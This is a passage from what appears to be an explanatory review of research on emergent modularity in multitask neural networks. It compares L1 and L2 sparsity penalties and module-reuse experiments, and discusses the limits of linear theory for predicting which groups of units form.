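Each condition had 30 runs. Without a penalty, the median scores after 5,000 passes were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the three matrices leading into the hidden layers. A weak L1 penalty raised the second and third scores to 0.44 and 0.48. An L1 penalty five times as strong raised the third score to 0.88, but the first matrix remained only weakly specialised. The L2 penalty produced larger modules that preserved their rules less well, and it gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers.

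When the researchers kept only one rule's module, the network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. Some of this selectivity is automatic because each output weight affects only one rule. The module for addition, for example, always excludes the other rules' output weights, however the hidden layers are organised. The specialisation scores are better evidence about the hidden layers because they leave out the output weights.

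The researchers also reused the modules without retraining, feeding the output of the addition module, together with a, into the multiplication module to compute a(a + b). At the two strongest penalties they displayed, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule. The modules therefore perform usable operations. However, we can't conclude that whole units specialised, because the modules are sets of weights and a single hidden unit can have weights in several modules.

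### Where the linear theory works

The linear theory would suggest the contrast between L1 and L2, since only L1 depends on the hidden rotation. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* supports its explanation with a linear approximation, in which an L1 penalty can identify the features each task needs if they are strong enough and not too correlated with the others. This argument doesn't cover how training creates those features or prove why deeper layers specialise more.

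The theory also predicts properties that do not depend on individual units well. These include the similarities between inputs in the classification networks and, once the gates are known, the learning curves of the ReLU networks in the context task. It also predicts much of how the classification networks generalise. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky proved that a linear network's average prediction on new inputs is the same as with random hidden features. Learning features only makes the sampled networks agree more closely. Greater agreement was also the main benefit in their nonlinear networks, so the groups of units added little to accuracy.

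Linear theory can't predict which groups will form. In the sigmoidal network, the codes depended on the target value for a wrong class. When the target was 0.1, there were six codes, one for each single class and one for each pair. At 0.3, the single-class codes for the two smaller classes had disappeared, and at 0.4 only the three pair codes remained. At 0.5, a code for all three classes appeared. The same changes in a linear network would alter the strengths and directions of its modes, but its units would still form one Gaussian cloud.

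The theory can also leave out a cause of modules, because a treatment that produces none in a linear network may still produce them in a nonlinear one. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, multiplicative noise produced modules in nonlinear networks but not in the linear control.
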